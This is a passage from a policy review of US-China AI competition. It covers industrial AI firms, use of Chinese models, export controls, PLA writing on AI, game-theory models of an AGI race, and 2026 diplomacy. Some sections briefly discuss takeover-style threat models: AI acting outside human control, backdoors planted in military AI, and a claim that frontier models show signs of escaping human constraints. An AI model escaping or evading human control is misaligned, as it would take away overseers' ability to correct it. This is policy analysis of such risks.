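| Self-driving | 7% (50) | 14% (60) |
| Manufacturing | 15% (110) | 30% (130) |
| Transport | 15% (110) | 26% (115) |
| Energy | 6% (45) | 12% (55) |
| Health and life sciences | 28% (210) | 17% (75) |

China's lead in physical industries is much smaller in numbers of firms than in percentages. China has slightly more AI developers working on manufacturing and about the same number working on transport, while the United States has more working on ground robots. China has a big lead only in humanoid robots. The Chinese counts are probably too low, because Chinese firms disclose less and the evidence came mainly from English-language sources, so China's real lead may be larger. Still, the percentages differ mostly because the United States has many software companies in addition to a physical AI sector of similar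 size.

In both the United States and China, 19 percent of firms use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. American firms mostly use it to improve language models' answers, while Chinese firms mostly use it to steer cars, adjust production lines or teach robots to walk.

Corporate structure probably explains some of this. Of the Chinese firms, 56.6 percent belong to diversified groups, compared with 28.8 percent of the American firms. A carmaker or power company that develops AI already has factories, vehicles or a grid to try it on. About 16 percent of the Chinese firms build AI mainly for use inside their own group, compared with about 10 percent of the American firms.

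The study has two limits as evidence about diffusion. It counts OpenAI and a small robotics startup as one firm each, so it can't show how much either country invests or sells. It also covers only firms that develop AI, which leaves out the much larger number that use it, such as a Chinese factory that buys a robot or an American law firm that subscribes to a chatbot.

According to Huxiu, the study concludes that China's wider range of robotics firms gives it a useful hedge, which the United States lacks, if more capable AI comes from robots and learning from the physical world. If it doesn't, China will have spent a lot on that hedge.

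### Who uses Chinese models

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) uses estimates of monthly website visits to measure use of seven American and 13 Chinese AI services, covering 135 countries from April 2024 to August 2025. Over that period, total visits more than tripled, from 2.4 billion to nearly 8.2 billion a month.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Visits to Chinese AI services rose from 136 million in December to 763 million in February, or from 3 percent to 13 percent of all visits. Other Chinese services also kept growing, so DeepSeek wasn't just taking their users. By August, the Chinese share had fallen to about 6 percent, and American services had about 93 percent.

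Chinese services did best in poorer countries and in countries close to Beijing. They passed 10 percent of visits in 30 countries and 20 percent in 11. In Yemen their share rose from about 5 percent to 35 percent. Before R1, a country's income per person had no visible relationship with its use of Chinese AI. Afterward the correlation was −0.25, which is statistically significant but small. Income accounts for about 6 percent of the variation between countries.

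Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that price explains the pattern. Chinese companies charged developers between a sixth and a quarter of American prices, but about 98 percent of ChatGPT's users were on the free version. Language support doesn't explain it either, because Chinese models had nearly caught up. China's government promotes AI cooperation with more countries than the US government does, but this diplomacy probably doesn't affect which chatbot people choose. The likely barrier before R1 was therefore quality, though the researchers say they don't know what drives people's choices now.

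The August 2026 firm study, which used data from OpenRouter, gives a very different impression. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to about 300 models through one account, and it counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Among the platform's top seven models, American models handled 85 to 90 percent of tokens at the end of 2024, and Chinese models almost none. By April 2026 their shares were about equal. Six of the nine busiest providers at the end of that month were Chinese.

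Timing explains part of the difference, because the web study ends in August 2025 and the Chinese share on OpenRouter rose further after that. But the share was already higher on OpenRouter that month, at about 16 percent of tokens compared with 6 percent of web visits.

The two sources also cover different users and uses. Web visits mostly capture ordinary users who open a chatbot in a browser. They miss phone apps, requests that software sends directly to a model, and open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Omitting those local copies probably understates China's share, because most of the leading American models aren't available to download. OpenRouter captures technically skilled developers who compare prices, and its data skew toward open models. It misses consumer chatbots, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and internal company systems. Nobody knows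 what share of all developer traffic goes through it.

Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. Chinese models on OpenRouter cost about a fifth to a quarter as much as American models with similar performance. If the two countries sold equal numbers of tokens at those prices, Chinese companies would collect only 17 to 20 percent of the revenue. Wang and Siler-Evans argue that labs need revenue from a large international user base to pay for the next generation of models.

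American companies appear to have dominated everyday chatbot use in 2025, while Chinese models appear to have become a normal choice for cost-conscious developers by early 2026. Neither chatbot use nor developers' choice of models measures how much AI raises output in a factory or a clinic, which is what is supposed to matter in the marathon.

### Open models and export controls

Chinese models' success with developers owes a lot to open weights. All six of the busy Chinese providers on OpenRouter release the weights of their flagship models, while the three American ones do not. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) see open models as a source of soft power. A foreign university or startup that builds on a Chinese model comes to depend on Chinese technology, and perhaps Chinese infrastructure, without any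 government having to persuade it.

They want Washington to support open American models more strongly, encourage firms to use permissive licenses, and adopt "a recalibration of export controls", all to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology. The paper's abstract doesn't specify whether recalibration means tighter controls, looser controls, or controls on different things, so it doesn't show which side they take in the argument about chips.

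The US government has trouble pursuing openness and control together. On June 12, 2026, it put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls, the first time it had controlled a frontier model and not just the chips behind it. It later lifted them. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed* notes that Z.ai and Moonshot released several highly capable open models at almost the same time. The controls gave foreign customers a new reason to worry about losing access to the American models, a risk they don't face with a Chinese model they have downloaded.

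### If AI speeds up its own development

The diffusion argument assumes that a rival can catch up with a new model before the leader gets too far ahead. That might stop being true if AI takes over much of the work of AI research. If a lab has a three-month lead and its AI makes its research four times faster, it will make a year's worth of progress at the old speed in the three months its rival needs to reach the lab's starting point. If each new model speeds up research again, the gap will keep growing, and adopting AI carefully in hospitals and factories will not close it.

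Compute would also matter more in that world, because the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on its chips. Slow followers could still copy published methods and study released models, but the leaders would be advancing faster.

For *Infinite Potential* (2025), Predd, Chessen and Smith ran exercises in which participants had to advise the US government after an AGI had been developed. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

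The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. American labs had far more compute than Chinese ones, which a fast acceleration would need. Yet late in the year, estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models ranged from about three to nine months, not clearly different from the seven-month average since 2023. If AI were already speeding up American labs enough to put them out of reach, Chinese models should have been falling further behind. This is only modest evidence against such an acceleration, since a lab that was accelerating might not release its best models.

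The government can prepare for AI progress to accelerate while still supporting the spread of existing AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends preparing for further automation of AI research, but only through measures that target dangerous development work and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. The conflict over chips is harder to resolve, because a chip running a lab's experiments can't process a hospital's queries at the same time.

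## The view that the race itself is dangerous and calls for limited cooperation

A third group of RAND papers looks at what could go wrong while the United States and China compete. Military AI is one worry, because a force that lets software choose targets could widen a war faster than its leaders can follow. So it matters what China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants from AI and which dangers its own writers see.

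### What the PLA wants from AI

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. It draws on 16 journals that PLA institutions publish or PLA researchers often write for, official media such as PLA Daily, and statements by senior officers.

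The PLA's term for building AI into its work is "intelligentization". Xi Jinping presents it as the last of three steps toward a world-class military by mid-century. Mechanization supplies modern weapons, informatization connects them and collects their data, and intelligentization uses AI to interpret the data and automate some of the weapons.

Most of the writing is about kill chains, the steps that lead from finding a target to striking it. Two officers from an air defense brigade describe a system a bit like a ride-hailing app. Commanders issue a list of targets in real time, and software compares the available weapons and assigns one to each target. Other researchers want AI to merge data from land, sea, air, space and cyber operations, coordinate swarms of drones, and keep data moving when an enemy jams the signal. A smaller body of work covers logistics, including automated warehouses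 and forecasts of how much fuel aircraft will need.

PLA writers discuss the obstacles fairly openly. The PLA has little real-world data on air combat or underwater operations, so they propose collecting more in exercises and filling the gaps with simulated data. They also worry about the PLA's officers, who have long been criticized within the PLA because they often cannot judge a situation or make decisions independently. AI could help such officers, but they would also need to ask it good questions and notice bad answers.

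They also expect AI to create new weaknesses. An enemy could plant backdoors in the software, feed it fake signals and maps, or attack the computing centers and power plants it needs. Even without an attack, a system can produce false information, or trap commanders in an "information cocoon" where they see only the options it presents.

Wang and colleagues found little about AI helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, AI escaping human control, political instability or escalation. They suggest that PLA researchers may not care about these problems, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilian experts, some of whom have written about them.

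The choice of journals may also explain some of the silence. They include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Modern Defense Technology* and *Electronic Information Warfare Technology*, where one wouldn't expect essays on nuclear escalation. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology did see an escalation risk, but in American weapons. They warned that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad.

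Published doctrine also can't show which capabilities the PLA has working. State television reported in January 2026 that one operator could control more than 200 drones in tests. But in the PLA publications, Wang and colleagues found conceptual discussion of faster decisions and cooperating machines, with no concrete applications. They could read only an abstract or summary of many articles, and they had no reliable way to tell which articles mattered.

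Contracts are a useful check because they show what the PLA pays for. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 2,857 AI-related defense contract notices and thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from January 2023 to December 2024. Spending on that scale means the interest in intelligentization goes beyond academic writing. But a contract notice doesn't show that a product worked or that troops use it, and the CSET and RAND evidence overlaps for only one year.

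China's police also use the official term "intelligentization". In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) call police intelligentization "a workaround, not a restructuring". Xi has centralized political authority over internal security, but the bureaucracy is still fragmented, and AI platforms are meant to give the center a better view of it without merging the agencies. Rinaldi and Mei think this attempt to remove old vulnerabilities may create new ones. As with the PLA, leaders hope software will make up for organizational weaknesses they have found hard to fix directly.

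### Where American and Chinese interests overlap

The dangers missing from the PLA's journals come largely from a list in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. Michael Chase and William Marcellino, who also worked on the PLA study, used the list in an August 2025 paper on whether AGI would push the United States and China toward conflict, competition or cooperation.

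The first problem is "wonder weapons", which would give a country a sudden and decisive military advantage. Interests conflict here because each country wants such a weapon and wants the other not to have it. The second problem, a systemic shift in power, is slower but also mostly a contest, since one country's share of world output or influence grows as the other's shrinks.

The third problem is that AI could enable nonexperts to make weapons of mass destruction. The two governments' interests overlap most here, because neither gains if a terrorist group can make a pathogen, and an epidemic that starts in one country can reach the other. The fourth is artificial entities with agency, or AI that acts on its own outside human control. Both governments would lose from that, but a government that trusts its own systems may see no reason to slow them down. The fifth is instability, in which the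 pursuit of AGI leads to a crisis or war that neither side wanted. Even so, either side may think it can gain by appearing more willing than the other to risk war.

Chase and Marcellino conclude that at least some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid the worst outcomes, but that it will require deliberate diplomacy. This judgment about incentives assumes that AGI is possible and that governments will recognize the risks.

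### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Parties with a shared interest can still fail to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the game at RAND in 1950.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the prisoner's dilemma to two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which involves less effort to reduce risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other adopts the technology later and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than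 half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents disasters such as uncontrolled AI, misuse or war.

The report expresses its payoffs only as symbols, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, a slow country has a one-in-four chance of beating a fast one, and the shared cost is 10. Each cell lists the American payoff first.

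| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| US: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| US: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 70 by racing and 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 50 by racing and 30 by holding back. The United States therefore races either way, and China does the same by the same reasoning. Each ends up with 50, when each would have had 60 if both had held back.

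If the shared harm rises to 30, a country that races alone gets 50, less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint, so neither country wants to break a deal. But if a country expects its rival to race, it still gets 30 by racing and only 10 by holding back. This is a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

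Whether a country races or cooperates depends on whether its gain from speeding up alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c. In the example, that gain is 0.25 × 80, or 20. Either fear of disaster or a smaller prize for coming first can therefore turn racing into cooperation. If the second country could catch up easily and coming second were worth 80, the gain from racing would fall to 5, and even the original c of 10 would make restraint stable. The diffusion argument matters here because a country that expects to do well by adopting AI has less reason to race to invent it.

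However large c becomes in this model, racing remains the best reply to a rival that races, because the rival's racing already creates the full danger. This result depends on the assumption that one reckless country is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their work. If a second racer added more than 20 points of danger in the example, holding back would be the better reply even to a racing rival.

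Restraint is also harder to sustain when leaders think AGI is close. In a longer version of the game, the countries choose repeatedly, AGI may arrive in any round, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the first example, racing alone gains a net 10 points. If each country sticks to one pace and AGI has an even chance of arriving in any round, restraint is stable only if careful development earns at least 10 points more per round than racing alone. If the chance is one in ten, just over 1 point more is enough.

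Even 1 point may be hard to find, since a faster developer often has better products to sell. Threats can help, and two countries might agree to hold back but race permanently if either one cheats. When AGI is far enough away, that deal can last as long as the countries are better off in the meantime when both are careful than when both race. But each country has to be able to detect cheating.

### From racing to sabotage and attack

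A country that fears losing the race can also attack its rival. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines when leaders might strike to stop a rival from getting AGI. As the newsletter Import AI reports, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Much the same beliefs make A much larger than B and produce the prisoner's dilemma.

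*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game between two countries in which sabotage is one of the moves. When the game is played once, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. This result follows from payoffs that Root assigned and isn't a forecast of how often real governments would sabotage each other.

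In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contributors disagree about whether the greatest risk comes from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell how close a rival is. A treaty that slowed both sides could reduce the risk from the race but prolong that ambiguous period.

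Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, which they think would deter conflict without disrupting American progress. They draw on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike gave each superpower less reason to shoot first. In the terms of the game, a country that can live with coming second has a higher B, so it has less reason to race or to attack. It can also build resilience without trusting anyone. The strategy depends on resilience being able to protect a country from a rival with a true wonder weapon, which is an open question.

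Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the two governments. RAND has withdrawn a broader 2025 report, *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, for further review, so its recommendations on Taiwan, the South China Sea and technology are best left aside for now.

### Three objections to cooperation

Critics doubt that either side could verify the other's compliance with an agreement. Counting missiles is easier than finding out what a company is training inside a data center. Any limit on compute would also have to tighten as algorithms improve. Past chip smuggling casts further doubt on a treaty that relies on knowing where chips are.

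Abraham and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that a shared fear of AGI will lead to cooperation only if the two governments can share information and verify each other's commitments. The best reply to the critics is that some kinds of cooperation need little verification. The two governments can set up an emergency phone line, or warn each other about a terrorist group, without inspecting each other's data centers. A joint slowdown would need more verification, and none of these papers shows that anyone could enforce one.

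Another objection is that talks would help China catch up. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives two examples. A test that measures whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also help train a model to carry them out. And research into how models work internally, though mainly meant to make them safer, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially valuable to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

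The risks of cooperation depend heavily on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) judges each area by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. By these criteria, procedures for reporting accidents look fairly safe to share, but detailed tests for dangerous abilities look much riskier.

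Washington could also prepare for cooperation without starting it. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarizes a RAND proposal for five lines of effort to keep future engagement possible. The proposal assumes, but does not show, that keeping this option open serves American interests. The assumption is reasonable if preparation requires few resources and reveals little.

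The last objection is that the models assume two similar countries that both want AGI. Beijing's policymakers seem more interested in productivity than in AGI, and private companies make many of the decisions in both countries. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if payoffs were unequal, perceptions differed, there were more players, or AGI never arrived.

If China values coming first at only 30 in the earlier example with a shared cost of 10, it has no wish to start a race. The United States still does, and once it races, China gains 2.5 points by racing too. One government's belief that the prize is huge is therefore enough to start the race, although even a modest extra cost would keep China out of it. If this is closer to the real situation, Washington can do more on its own to calm the race than the symmetrical model implies.

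Some outside critics reject the dilemma altogether. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the RAND model, this holds only if the shared harm is great enough and each side expects the other to hold back too. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous AGI is and how much the winner would gain, which game theory can't determine.

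### Official contact in late 2026

Washington and Beijing have agreed on one narrow point before, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A few years earlier, according to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, defense officials in each capital strongly suspected the other side of putting AI on or near "the button".

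Broader talks began to take shape in 2026. Hass and Chan note in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on May 14 and 15, Treasury officials said the two leaders would discuss cooperation on AI security and threats from nonstate actors. The two countries' interests overlap most in this area. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the AI dialogue one of the summit's most important results, but warns that agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if their agencies can't evaluate models, define danger thresholds and follow through.

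Expectations rose again before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation. They warned that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

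The two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) recount in *Before the first AI crisis*. Before the summit, US officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk. Such a line would directly address the experts' scenario without requiring either country to slow down or open its labs.

In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on loss of control over AI, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The subject is clearly not off limits in China, whatever the reason PLA journals have not discussed uncontrolled AI.
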